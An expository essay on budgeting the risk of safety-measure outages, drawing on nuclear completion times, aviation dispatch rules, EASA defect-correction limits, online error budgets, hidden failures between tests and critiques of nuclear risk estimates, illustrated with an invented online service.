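The refilling allowance is probably best for a system that never stops, because it limits both the longest outage and the yearly total while leaving a little room for maintenance after a bad week. However, any repair lasting more than about 22 hours exceeds it. If such repairs are common, a rolling year with a separate limit on single outages would suit the operator better.

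All these methods let an operator take on the same risk every year forever, whereas a lifetime total measures how much risk accumulates. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which is about space settlements, calculates that a 99 percent chance of going a century without a catastrophe requires a catastrophe rate of no more than about 10⁻⁴ a year. This is a design example, not a proposed standard for society. The invented service would reach that rate through normal operation alone, and its outage budget would raise the chance of a serious event over the century from 1 to 2 percent. To stay at 1 percent, the operator could halve the normal rate and allow only 44 hours of outage a year.

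A lifetime total is dangerous as the only limit. Over a hundred years, the example budget would allow 8,848 hours, slightly more than a full year, so the operator could run without the measure for the entire first year. Nobody knows how long most services will last, and an optimistic estimate also makes the allowance larger. The total should carry over when the service changes owner or gets new software, as long as the same people remain at risk.

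### Charging by activity

So far, the calculation assumes that the service is equally busy all the time. If its activity doubles, twice as many things can go wrong in each hour, so an hour without the safety measure uses twice as much of the risk budget. Exposure is the amount of activity that can cause harm, such as operating hours, flights or requests. Safety engineers already set many limits per unit of exposure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. NTNU describes the fatal accident rate, which is the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, or about the total hours 1,000 people work in 50 years at 2,000 hours a year.

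Suppose the invented service normally runs on 100 identical, equally busy copies, for a total of 876,000 copy-hours a year. The budget of 10⁻⁴ covers about 8,850 copy-hours without the safety measure, or 88 hours for all 100 copies. If the operator adds another 100 copies, the budget covers 44 hours for the whole service.

When copies lose their protection at different times, the correct charge is the total number of copy-hours without protection. If an operator updates the safety measure on 100 copies one at a time, and each is unprotected for an hour, the work takes 100 hours and the charge is 100 copy-hours. This equals the charge for leaving all 100 copies unprotected for one hour. Counting every hour in which any copy is unprotected would charge 100 hours and put the service over its limit, while counting only the hours in which every copy is unprotected would charge nothing.

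Deciding whether the budget should grow with activity is harder. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per working hour for critical aircraft functions such as flight control. Under an hourly limit, each hour of use stays equally safe however many aircraft fly, but the expected number of failures rises with total hours. This suits passengers, who mostly care about the flight they are on. People an accident could harm even if they never use the service, such as those who live near a plant, face the total risk. For them, the budget should stay fixed as the service grows, so a service ten times its present size would be allowed about nine hours of outage a year.

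An operator can add up the exposure of many copies to count risk against the budget, but the same total can mislead as evidence of safety. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns against pooling operating time from correlated facilities for this second purpose. A hundred copies that have run the same software for one uneventful year may all share an untriggered fault, so they provide much less reassurance than a hundred years of independent operation.

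### Partial outages

If a fault affects only part of the service, the operator can count only the affected share of exposure against the budget. A filter that misses a tenth of all requests for five hours uses as much of the budget as a complete filter outage of half an hour.

Charging a partial outage in proportion to the share of traffic it affects works only if that share is typical. If the unfiltered tenth contains half of the dangerous requests, the charge should be five times higher. The method also fails when someone is looking for the gap. If each request has an independent one-in-ten chance of avoiding the filter, a person who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once. The operator should therefore charge a partial outage at close to the full rate for deliberate misuse, unless something limits repeated attempts.

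Sometimes a safety measure still covers everything but works less well. In the example, the working measure stops 99 percent of serious events. If a fault reduced that to 90 percent, the risk rate would rise from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ a year, an increment of 9 × 10⁻⁴. Eleven hours at 90 percent would use as much of the budget as one hour without the measure. A small loss of performance can therefore use up the budget if it lasts long enough, which in this case is about 40 days.

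### Stopping before the budget is gone

An operator who has used up the budget has to move the system into a safe state, in which it no longer needs the missing measure. This does not always require switching everything off. The 2003 IEC edition allowed a plant to shut down only the part of the process that relied on the faulty equipment. An online service might disable one function, or hold risky requests until a person has checked them.

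The safe state may need safety measures of its own. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* quotes a note to the IEC 61508 definition of a safe state, which says that a system may have to pass through intermediate safe states and that some safe states last only while the equipment is continuously controlled. For example, a shut-down reactor may still need cooling. The operator should identify the right safe state for each measure in advance, because the best response to one fault may depend on equipment that another fault has disabled.

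Stopping can also cause accidents. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* gives the example of railway signalling that shuts down unnecessarily. Staff then have to control the trains by hand until they have a full picture of the situation, and may mistakenly let two trains onto the same section of track. When an online service stops, some of the risk may move elsewhere, because users may switch to a less protected alternative. The operator's own risk account would not include that risk.

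If stopping and restarting the invented service carries a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶, that is the same risk as running for about 4.4 hours without the safety measure. As at the example nuclear plant, it is safer to keep running through a shorter repair. For longer repairs, the operator must begin stopping the service while some of the budget remains. If the transition takes two hours with the measure still out, it uses as much of the budget as 6.4 hours without the measure, so the operator can run without it for about 82 hours before beginning to stop.

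Reducing the service can extend the risk budget with less disruption than stopping it. Cutting activity to a quarter makes the remaining budget last four times as long, if the remaining activity is no more dangerous than average. Cutting the most dangerous activity first makes it last even longer. Schneider Electric, which sells industrial safety equipment, quotes a requirement in IEC 61511 for similar limits when a safety system is in bypass, meaning workers have disconnected it for testing or repair. The procedures must include compensating measures and process operating limits, and must tell operators the maximum time allowed in bypass.

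The operator also needs to keep some of the budget for breakdowns. Suppose the safety measure breaks down four times a year on average, and each repair takes eight hours. If the breakdowns are independent, there will be seven or fewer in about 95 percent of years, so a reserve of 56 hours is usually enough. After setting aside the 6.4 hours for a safe stop, the operator has 26 hours left for planned work.

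That is less than a third of the budget, so the operator may be tempted to use the reserve. ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical industry, says that a factory machine should run in a degraded condition only for a limited time and after defined faults, not as a regular operating mode. A service that never stops cannot follow this rule completely, because some maintenance has to happen during operation, but its operator can still require that planned work not use the reserve.

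### Keeping the account

The operator can automate most of this. The procedure below uses a rolling year and runs once a minute. "State" means whether each safety measure is working, missing or weakened.

```
every minute:
    charge = 0
    for each group of copies in the same state:
        extra = risk per unit of activity in this state
                - risk per unit with everything working
        charge = charge + extra × activity of the group
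    record the charge and the time

    left = budget - charges from the last 365 days
    stop_cost = risk of the transition
                + extra risk while it takes place

    if risk rate > momentary ceiling
       or part of the minimum set is missing:
        go to the safest state available
    else if left <= stop_cost:
        go to the planned safe state
    else if left <= stop_cost + reserve:
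        end planned outages and reduce service
```

The procedure bases each deduction from the budget on the complete state so that it counts overlapping outages correctly. Giving each measure its own budget would be simpler but could miss the extra risk from overlaps. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the risk of AI systems, combines separate budgets by limiting the total risk over a fixed period to the sum of three component budgets plus an allowance for interactions. It warns that in a complex system this allowance may need its own estimate.

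If somebody discovers an outage late, the operator must record it from when it began, and the balance may turn out to have been negative for weeks. A breakdown can also take the balance below zero before the service reaches a safe state. The account should keep the negative figure, because resetting it to zero would cancel the charge for the worst outages.

Suppose the service has used 60 of its 88 hours over the past year when a fault disables the safety measure on 40 percent of its copies, while activity is twice the normal level. Each hour now uses as much of the budget as 0.8 hours of a full outage at normal activity. The balance is already below the reserve, so the operator has to end any planned work and reduce the service. If activity stayed at double the normal level, the service would have to start shutting down after about 28 hours. Returning to normal activity would extend that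 to about 58 hours, and the service would not have to stop if the repair was finished by then.

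## How aviation and online services budget for faults

Airlines and large online services already keep such accounts because their aircraft and servers are in use most of the time. An airliner can depart with broken equipment under rules that specify what may be broken and for how long.

### Repair deadlines by category

An airliner's manufacturer draws up a master minimum equipment list of items that may be out of action at departure, and a regulator approves it. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. The list sets conditions for each item, such as a second working unit or an extra crew procedure. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work.

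Most items fall into one of three categories with fixed repair intervals. Airlines have three calendar days to repair a category B item, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day they find the fault. Each category A item has its own deadline, which may be a number of flights. Airlines can often extend a B or C interval once, under a procedure their regulator has approved.

These repair deadlines are fixed, like the ordinary completion times at nuclear plants, and have similar gaps. They limit how long each repair can take but not how often the same item can break in a year. American minimum equipment lists contain an instruction for airlines to consider how several broken items might interact, but no number for the combined risk.

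A fault on the minimum equipment list can also be a symptom of a more serious one. In August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 returned to its stand in Madrid because the heater on a temperature probe was running on the ground, when it should run only in flight. Mechanics disconnected the heater and released the aircraft under the list, which allowed flight without probe heating if the crew did not expect ice. The crew took off without extending the flaps, the warning that should have alerted them did not sound, and 154 people died. The heater and the warning both depended on a relay that senses whether the aircraft is on the ground. Spanish investigators suspected the relay but could not establish why the warning had failed.

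### Averaging over an engine's faults

Engine controls have a more mathematical scheme, called time-limited dispatch. Prescott and Andrews trace it to the 1980s, when electronic controllers replaced the hydromechanical systems that had governed thrust, and pilots no longer had those systems as a backup. Designers therefore duplicated much of the electronics, which raised the question of how long an aircraft could fly with one of the duplicates broken.

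The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a revised policy in *Policy for Time Limited Dispatch (TLD) of Engines* (2001). SAE International's *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2018), first issued in 1997 and also known as ARP5107, is the industry standard for the TLD calculation. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, added its version to the certification rules for engines in *CS-Engines Amendment 1*.

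The scheme counts losses of thrust control, in which the crew can no longer adjust an engine's thrust properly or the thrust swings unacceptably. The manufacturer estimates how often this would happen in each state of the controller and weights each estimate by the share of flight hours the fleet spends in that state:

Average rate = Σ pᵢ × λᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of flight hours in state i, and λᵢ is the rate at which thrust control is lost in that state. For large airliners, the average rate must not exceed 10 losses per million engine flight hours, a level chosen to match the older hydromechanical controls. A loss of thrust control is usually not an accident, because the other engine still works. A hundred twin-engined aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could have six such losses a year and stay within the limit.

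In this invented example, a minor fault occurs once every 5,000 hours, and the airline repairs it after 250 hours. A more serious fault occurs once every 10,000 hours, and the airline repairs it after 125 hours.

| State of the controller | Share of flight hours | Losses of thrust control per million hours | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 93.75% | 4 | 3.75 |
| Minor fault | 5% | 40 | 2.00 |
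| Serious fault | 1.25% | 90 | 1.13 |
| Average | | | 6.9 |

The average is well below 10, but to allow for errors in the analysis, EASA requires the manufacturer to repeat the calculation with both repair times doubled. That raises the average here to 9.75, which just passes. In EASA's example, a manufacturer wants to allow 150 hours to repair serious faults, so it uses 300 in the calculation. The average then stays within the limit until minor faults last 2,700 hours, so the manufacturer can allow at most half that, 1,350 hours, to repair them.

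Because the average includes the hours with no fault, a more reliable controller allows more time for repairs. If the fault-free rate in the table fell from 4 to 2, the longest interval the calculation could support for minor faults would rise from about 267 hours to 382. A budget that counts only the added risk, like the one for the invented service in the previous section, would give the operator almost no extra time for the same improvement.

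An average alone would allow a few very dangerous flights among many safe ones, so the scheme also limits the rate in each state in which the aircraft may depart. That rate must not exceed 100 per million hours (ten times the permitted average), or 75 for the longer repair interval. The serious fault in the table has a rate of 90, so it qualifies only for the shorter interval. A controller that has lost much of its redundancy gets the shorter interval even if its calculated rate is low. EASA describes these figures as illustrations that manufacturers may use as defaults when they lack their own supporting data.

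Some conditions apply regardless of the average. With the known fault present, no further single failure in the controller may produce a hazardous engine effect. For example, overspeed protection must work at departure, since one more fault might increase the fuel flow. This requirement is stricter than the American nuclear rule, which relaxes the single failure criterion during a completion time. The engine must also still withstand ice, hail, birds and lightning.

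New controllers are allowed less time in service with a fault because the calculation leaves out some causes of failure. It relies largely on databases of electronic components, which cover random breakdowns but not errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. Those errors tend to appear only in service. Until a controller has a stable record, which may take 250,000 engine flight hours, EASA's default limits are 125 hours for serious faults and 250 for minor ones. At 3,000 flight hours a year, that is about 15 and 30 days.

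Regulators have adjusted these limits in response to industry objections. EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 03-2005* records that the draft rule set the maturity threshold at a million hours. Rolls-Royce pointed out that the original FAA policy used 250,000, and EASA adopted that figure. Rolls-Royce also objected that 125 hours no longer reflected practice, and EASA acknowledged that it had accepted other limits, such as 300 hours, when manufacturers justified them.

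If the cockpit does not display a fault, the airline does not know when to start counting toward the repair limit. It may instead inspect the controller periodically and assume that any fault it finds arose halfway through the interval between inspections. That interval can then be twice the repair limit, or 250 hours for serious faults in a new controller. The average exposure is the same, but a fault that arises just after an inspection can last the full 250 hours.

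Manufacturers must compare the rate in service with their prediction, which gives the scheme a check that a fixed repair deadline lacks. The comparison does not show how reliably airlines meet the deadlines. Regulators can also withdraw the permission if experience in service is poor. PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Software Fix for High-Power Jet Engines* describes an order for two versions of the GE90 engine. The order requires new control software and keeps an earlier ban on dispatch, along with a change to the minimum equipment list.

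### Correcting a defect in a flying fleet

Sometimes a design fault or a faulty batch of parts affects hundreds of aircraft at once. Grounding them all until engineers have a remedy is safest for their passengers, but it can halt a large part of an airline's service. European guidance in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2022) uses the risk an aircraft is allowed to accumulate over its whole life to set how long the affected aircraft may keep flying.

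EASA's guidance starts from a target of no more than one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour, from causes related to the aircraft's condition. If an aircraft spent a tenth of its life at ten times that risk, its lifetime average would nearly double, which EASA considers might not be in the public interest. The guidance instead allows defects to add a third to the basic design risk, so three quarters of the target covers the design and the remaining quarter is an allowance for defects discovered later.

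The guidance assumes that an aircraft will fly 60,000 hours in its life and encounter ten such defects. The rest is arithmetic:

Lifetime allowance = ¼ × 10⁻⁷ × 60,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻³

Allowance per defect = 1.5 × 10⁻³ ÷ 10 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴

Average time to correct the defect = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ (added risk per hour)

Suppose faulty valves add a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, even after airlines introduce extra inspections and crew drills. The aircraft may then fly for an average of 300 hours before mechanics replace the valves. At 3,000 flight hours a year, that is a little over five weeks, which EASA's table lists as six.

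A large fleet may get less time, because the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet during the correction period must not exceed 0.1. If 1,000 aircraft have the valves, 300 hours each would bring the expected number of catastrophes to 0.15, so the average must fall to 200 hours per aircraft. The cap reduces the allowed time once the fleet exceeds about 670 aircraft. A one in ten chance of losing an airliner is still high, at 10,000 times the 10⁻⁵ limit for a single nuclear outage, although the harms are very different.

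The guidance also limits the risk at any moment to 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is 20 times the target. At that limit, a single defect adds twice as much risk as all other causes of fatal accidents combined, including pilot error and weather. The calculation would still allow 75 hours of flying at the limit. Above it, EASA considers grounding the only option, except perhaps for specially authorised flights to return empty aircraft to base.

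The time limit is an average over the fleet. If mechanics correct the aircraft at a steady pace, the last one flies with the defect for about twice the average time and takes on about twice the allowed risk. Airlines may not lower the average risk by counting aircraft known to be free of the defect. But if they know that some aircraft have it and cannot tell which, they may average the risk over the whole fleet.

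Under this second rule, whether an aircraft may fly depends on what the airlines know. In the example, the average of 5 × 10⁻⁷ might come from 100 aircraft that each have a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶, mixed in with 900 sound ones. All 1,000 may fly until engineers identify the 100, which are above the ceiling and must then stop flying. The average is a fair estimate of the risk to a passenger who boards one of the 1,000 at random, but using it gives airlines a reason not to hurry the search.

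The calculation also assumes that the risk per hour stays constant, as *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* points out. Cracks and worn parts, however, become more dangerous with use. If a defect's risk starts at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the formula allows 1,500 hours. If that risk doubles every 500 hours, the total risk over those 1,500 hours is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the allowance.

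The steps in EASA's guidance do not include a running total for each aircraft. An aircraft with 20 such defects in its life could use twice its lifetime allowance even if each defect was corrected by its own deadline. EASA describes the calculated deadline as a theoretical maximum and a starting point for judgement, and says that nobody should use it to avoid a quicker correction that would cause little expense or disruption. The UK's ALARP duty is similar in this respect. When EASA makes a correction mandatory, its order, called an airworthiness directive, sets the binding deadline. A record of airlines meeting those deadlines would therefore show that they obey the orders, but not whether the risk estimates behind the deadlines were right.

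### Error budgets for online services

In online services, a "budget" is closer to a running balance that failures reduce. In site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed for running large services, a team chooses a target such as 99.9 percent success. The remaining 0.1 percent is its error budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget for that period allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure. Teams often count requests instead, so a service that handles 100 million requests a month may fail 100,000 of them.

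The team monitors how quickly it is using the budget with a figure called the burn rate:

Burn rate = share of requests failing ÷ share allowed to fail

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. If 1.44 percent of requests fail, the burn rate is 14.4 and the budget lasts 50 hours. A complete outage has a burn rate of 1,000.

Google's 2018 Site Reliability Workbook recommends separate alerts for different rates of budget use, with example thresholds for a 99.9 percent target. Software pages an engineer if the service has used 2 percent of its budget in an hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5 percent in six hours (a burn rate of 6). Using 10 percent in three days (a burn rate of 1) produces a ticket for someone to handle in working hours. In a complete outage, the fastest alert goes off within a minute. A low error rate takes longer to trigger an alert but does less damage in the meantime.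 Each alert also checks a much shorter recent period, so that it stops soon after the problem does.

When the budget runs out, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Under Google's sample policy, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again over a four-week rolling window. The reason is that changes cause most outages, about 70 percent in Google's experience. The budget also settles a common dispute between developers, who want to release quickly, and the engineers who keep the service running, by letting developers take risks while some budget remains.

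Teams are therefore free to use up the rest of their budget, and Google has sometimes done so deliberately. Its internal locking service, Chubby, was so reliable that other teams built systems that could not work without it. In quarters when Chubby had far exceeded its reliability target, its engineers took it down to expose those systems. This is sensible when an outage causes only a few failed requests. A nuclear plant that disabled its diesel generators at the end of the year because it had some budget left would only add risk.

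Most of what outsiders know about these policies comes from companies that promote them. A freeze is voluntary, and managers can make exceptions when a launch matters to them. Few companies publish how often they exhaust a budget or whether a freeze follows. Google's sample policy exempts some failures from the freeze, including those caused by a company-wide network problem. That is fair to the team, but such an exemption would be wrong in a safety budget, because the danger to the public does not depend on whose fault an outage is.

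### Counting failures or counting harm

An error budget cannot serve as a safety limit because it measures whether a service responds, and a service can respond perfectly while its safety measures are down. If a filter for dangerous requests fails and lets everything through, the service uses none of its error budget because users still get answers. A filter that fails by blocking everything uses up the budget in 43.2 minutes, although the blocked requests cause no harm.

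Counting the minutes in which a safety measure is missing would be an improvement, but each minute would still have to be weighted by the risk it adds, as it is for nuclear outages. For the invented service in the previous section, 43.2 minutes without the main safety measure add about 8 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk. If the risk increment were a hundred times larger, the same 43.2 minutes would add about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is most of an annual budget of 10⁻⁴.

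The aviation schemes count something closer to harm, but their accounts are less complete.

| Scheme | What it counts | Period | Momentary ceiling | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum equipment list | Days or flights with an item broken | Each fault separately | None, but unlisted equipment must work | Repair the item or stop flying |
| Time-limited dispatch | Losses of thrust control | Average over all the fleet's flight hours | Ten times the permitted average | Repair the fault or stop flying |
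| European correction time | Probability of a catastrophe | An aircraft's life, divided into ten equal shares | 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour | Correct the defect or ground the aircraft |
| Error budget | Failed requests or minutes | Usually four weeks or 30 days | None | Stop releases but keep the service running |

Airlines and online services respond differently because their failures differ. An airline can stop flying an aircraft because an aircraft on the ground is in a safe state, but an online service that shut down to protect its error budget would add to the failures counted against that budget. Freezing releases makes new faults less likely but does nothing about a safety measure that is already missing, so a safety budget also has to require a move to a safe state.

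The burn rate is still useful when the budget counts risk. It is then the risk increment divided by the annual budget, which for the invented service is 9.9 × 10⁻³ divided by 10⁻⁴, or 99. At that rate, the annual budget would last 88 hours, as before. An alert set to go off when an outage had used 1 percent of the budget would reach an engineer after about 53 minutes, or a little over five minutes if the service were ten times as busy.

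## Outages nobody has noticed and errors in the risk estimate

An operator can count an outage against a budget only once it knows about the outage. Faults in standby equipment can stay hidden until somebody runs it, as at Palo Verde, and a filter that lets everything through may look from outside like a filter with nothing to block. The amount counted also depends on the estimated risk increment, which may be wrong. Either problem can leave the recorded risk well within the budget while the people at risk are exposed to far more than the budget allows.

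### Between one test and the next

Suppose a safety measure fails silently at an average rate μ (the Greek letter mu), and the operator tests it at regular intervals of length T. The chance of a failure in one interval is about μT, as long as that number is small. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The expected hidden outage per interval is therefore μT × T/2. Dividing by T gives the share of time without protection:

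Hidden unavailability ≈ μT / 2

The invented service from the earlier sections can run for 88 hours a year without its main safety measure. If the measure fails silently once every two years on average, μ is 0.5 a year.

| Test interval | Average hidden outage per year | Average length of one hidden outage | Share of the 88-hour allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 182 hours | 365 hours | 206% |
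| Weekly | 42 hours | 84 hours | 47% |
| Daily | 6 hours | 12 hours | 7% |

With monthly tests, hidden failures alone use twice the allowance, before counting any repairs or servicing. With tests about every 15 days, they would still use all of it.

These are long-run averages. In about 60 percent of years the measure never fails silently. When it does, monthly testing leaves it out for an average of 365 hours, about four times the annual allowance of 88 hours. Even with weekly tests, nearly half of all silent failures would last longer than 88 hours. To be sure that one silent failure cannot exceed the budget, an operator has to test at least every three and a half days, and more often to leave time for the repair.

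If each test takes the measure out of service for a time τ (tau), testing adds τ/T to the unavailability, and the total is smallest when T = √(2τ/μ). For a five-minute test, the best interval is about 54 hours, which leaves the measure unavailable for 27 hours a year. Daily tests would raise this to 36 hours, most of it spent testing.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. Suppose the daily test cannot detect a tenth of failures, which only a yearly overhaul reveals. These occur 0.05 times a year and stay hidden for six months on average, adding 219 hours of unnoticed outage a year. A perfect test run only once a month would leave fewer unnoticed hours than that, so making the daily test more thorough would help far more than running it more often.

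In an extreme case, workers dismantling the Big Rock Point reactor in Michigan in 1998 found the discharge pipe of its backup shutdown system severed. The system was meant to inject a liquid to stop the chain reaction if the control rods failed. It had been useless for 13 to 18 years, according to Lochbaum (2000), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Any tests the plant ran in those years did not reveal the break.

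### Charging an outage after the fact

When equipment fails a test, the operator often doesn't know when the outage began. The NRC's handbook for its own analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), has rules for estimating how long it lasted. If the failure happened when the equipment last ran, or if nobody knows the cause, the analyst counts the whole time since the last successful run. If a thorough investigation shows that the equipment could have failed at any time since then, as with corrosion, the analyst counts half. In both cases, the analyst normally adds the repair time.

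Suppose the hypothetical service's weekly test fails and the repair takes eight hours. The charge is 176 hours under the first rule (the full week plus the repair) and 92 under the second (half the week plus the repair). Both exceed the yearly allowance, but the first is nearly twice the second. It is sensible to charge the full interval at once and reduce the charge if the evidence supports a later start. This gives the operator a reason to investigate and keeps the estimate conservative in the meantime. An online service may be able to date the failure exactly from its logs.

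Some machines pass their tests when they are already unfit for a real emergency. In the handbook's example, a machine runs for four hours in each monthly test, wears only while running, and breaks down at the end of September. The NRC's risk models typically require such equipment to run for 24 hours. From the beginning of April, this machine had less than 24 hours of running left, so the analyst counts a six-month outage, even though the machine passed its tests from April to August.

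The NRC usually counts no more than a year of an outage and mentions any longer period as a separate consideration. This works for grading single events, but a budget that did the same would count only one of Big Rock Point's 13 or more years. An operator should record the full length even if the rolling window covers only the last 365 days, because the years outside the window show how wrong the earlier accounts were.

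A late discovery can also change the charge for other outages. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the example of a diesel generator that fails its monthly test and is found to have been inoperable all month, during which workers had the other diesel out for five days of planned maintenance. At the example nuclear plant, the operators would have charged those five days at 10⁻⁴ a year, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. But the plant had no working diesel for those five days, so the increment was 10⁻² a year. The corrected total for the month is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the recorded figure and 14 times the yearly budget. The plant was also far above its momentary ceiling during the maintenance, which the operators could not have known at the time.

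### When the risk increment is too low

If the true risk increment is ten times the estimate, the budget covers only about nine hours without the measure instead of 88. An operator who uses all 88 hours would add 10⁻³ to the probability of a serious event instead of 10⁻⁴, and the account would not show the excess.

Uncertainty by a large factor in either direction is a reason for a smaller allowance even if the analyst has no bias, because the errors do not cancel out. Suppose the true increment is equally likely to be ten times the estimate or a tenth of it. The average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5, so the expected increment is about five times the estimate and the allowance should be about 17 hours.

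Subtracting the normal risk rate from the rate during an outage cancels some errors. If a PRA leaves out an accident that the diesels could not prevent, both rates are too low by the same amount and the increment is still correct. Omitting an accident that the diesels could help prevent makes the increment too low. The most damaging errors are in the estimated failure probability of whatever protection remains during the outage, because the increment is roughly proportional to that probability.

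That chance is often hard to estimate. A backup that has passed 100 out of 100 tests might fail one time in 1,000, but a backup that fails 30 times as often, or three times in 100, would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. It is even harder to estimate how often human actions will fail. The example plant's increment is based on the assumption that batteries, portable generators and the operators save the core in four blackouts out of five. If they would succeed in only two out of five, the increment triples.

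Common cause failure has a particularly large effect on hidden outages. Suppose the invented service adds a second, identical safety measure and tests both on the same day each month. If they fail independently, both are down together for an average of (μT)²/3 of the time, or about five hours a year, compared with 182 hours for one measure alone. If one failure in ten comes from a shared defect that disables both, they are down together for about 22 hours a year, four-fifths of it because of the shared defect. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the time both measures are down by a factor of about four, and so overstate the benefit of the second measure.

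### Outages that come at the worst time

Multiplying the risk increment by the length of an outage works if outages fall at times of ordinary danger. If they tend to come when the danger is high, the product of the two averages leaves something out:

Average added risk rate = share of time out × average increment + covariance

The covariance is positive when outages and high increments tend to coincide. Suppose storms occur for 1 percent of the year and raise the risk increment 20-fold. They raise its yearly average by only 19 percent. But if storms also damage the safety measure, so that half of its outage hours fall during storms, the average increment during an outage is 8.8 times the yearly average, and the allowance falls from 88 hours to about ten. Planned maintenance on calm days makes the covariance negative, so the simple product overstates the risk.

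Sometimes a single event creates the emergency and disables the protection against it, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems, and the operators had to shut the reactor down and cool it by other means. The NRC puts the probability that this event would damage the core at 0.4. A calculation that treated fires and pump failures as independent would give a far lower figure. The remedy is to include such events explicitly in the risk model, with the equipment they would disable marked as failed, and to count each outage against the budget at the risk rate for the conditions at the time.

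An intelligent adversary is a harder problem because it can choose when to attack. If the hypothetical service lacks its safety measure for 1 percent of the year, an attack at a random moment has a 1 percent chance of happening while the measure is down. An attacker who can see when the measure is down will wait until then. Even if only one attacker in ten can do this, the share of attacks that happen while the measure is down rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent.

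Against such an attacker, the length of an outage matters less than whether it is long enough to exploit. Eighty-eight one-hour outages use as much of the risk budget as one 88-hour outage, but they give the attacker 88 opportunities. An attacker might also cause the outage, for instance by flooding a filter with traffic until it fails, and then the outage frequency used in the calculation no longer depends on the equipment alone. An operator can reduce the danger by keeping outages secret and varying their timing. For the functions that attackers want most, blocking requests while the measure is down is safer than relying on an estimated probability of what an attacker will do.

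### The critics' case

In August 2000, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who later criticised the Palo Verde extensions, made the most detailed attack on nuclear risk estimates. He argued that experience contradicted the assumptions behind them. The assessments assumed that plants met all safety requirements, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that the design was sound, although the NRC had counted 3,540 design errors in the decade to 1994. They used constant failure rates, which ignored ageing, and assumed that the reactor vessel could never break.

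The NRC largely agreed about design errors. Ashok Thadani, then its director of research, told a 1999 meeting that leaving them out of risk estimates was a recognised weakness. Thadani explained the omission by saying that design errors are not random, because a plant either has one or does not. That is true of the plant, but someone who does not know whether it has a design error can still estimate the probability, and leaving design errors out amounts to setting that probability to zero.

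Human error was another gap in the risk estimates. Lochbaum cites a government laboratory's study of 20 operating events in which human performance accounted for an average of more than 90 percent of an event's importance, compared with 5 to 8 percent of risk in the plants' own assessments. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since events that attract investigators are more likely than others to involve mistakes, but the researchers also found that the models lacked most of the kinds of error seen in the events.

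Without a common standard, risk estimates for similar plants differed widely. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share a standardised design, yet by their owners' estimates, flooding in the same room was ten times as likely to damage the core at Callaway, and a small pipe break was 20 times as likely to do so. If the estimated risk added by a diesel generator outage also differed tenfold, a budget that allowed a 36-day outage at one plant would allow less than four days at the other. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the owner first estimated one core damage accident in 3,030 years, but a recalculation gave one in 12,500 years.

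Lochbaum also compared reported failures with one owner's estimate that the backup shutdown system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. At the usual rate of testing, that meant one failure every 40 to 119 years across the 35 American reactors with such systems. A quick search found three reports of systems out of action in 20 months, including the severed pipe at Big Rock Point. The owners of the other two reported them only as inoperable, so they may not have been complete failures. But if the estimate was right, the chance of even one complete failure in that time was about 4 percent at most.

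Lochbaum concluded that some estimates were too low by a factor of up to 100, and that the NRC should stop relaxing requirements until the models improved. One example was the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which got permission to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. By the formula for hidden unavailability, that change alone makes an undetected failure in those valves last five times as long on average.

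### The reply from the NRC and the industry

Critics of the study, including the NRC, objected that it relied on old plant assessments when owners had newer ones. That October, according to the NRC transcript, Lochbaum told the NRC's advisory committee that only the old ones were public. The newer assessments may have been better, but outsiders had no way to check.

The longer-term answer was to set standards for PRAs. The next item on the committee's agenda was the industry's guideline for peer review of PRAs (NRC, 2000). The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200 for trial use in February 2004 and then tested it with the industry (Tschiltz, 2005, *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program*). The current version, NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), endorses, with some exceptions, a standard from two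 engineering societies that lists what a PRA must contain. Qualified reviewers check each model against the standard and record its weaknesses. NRC staff can then skip a full review and concentrate on the model's key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns.

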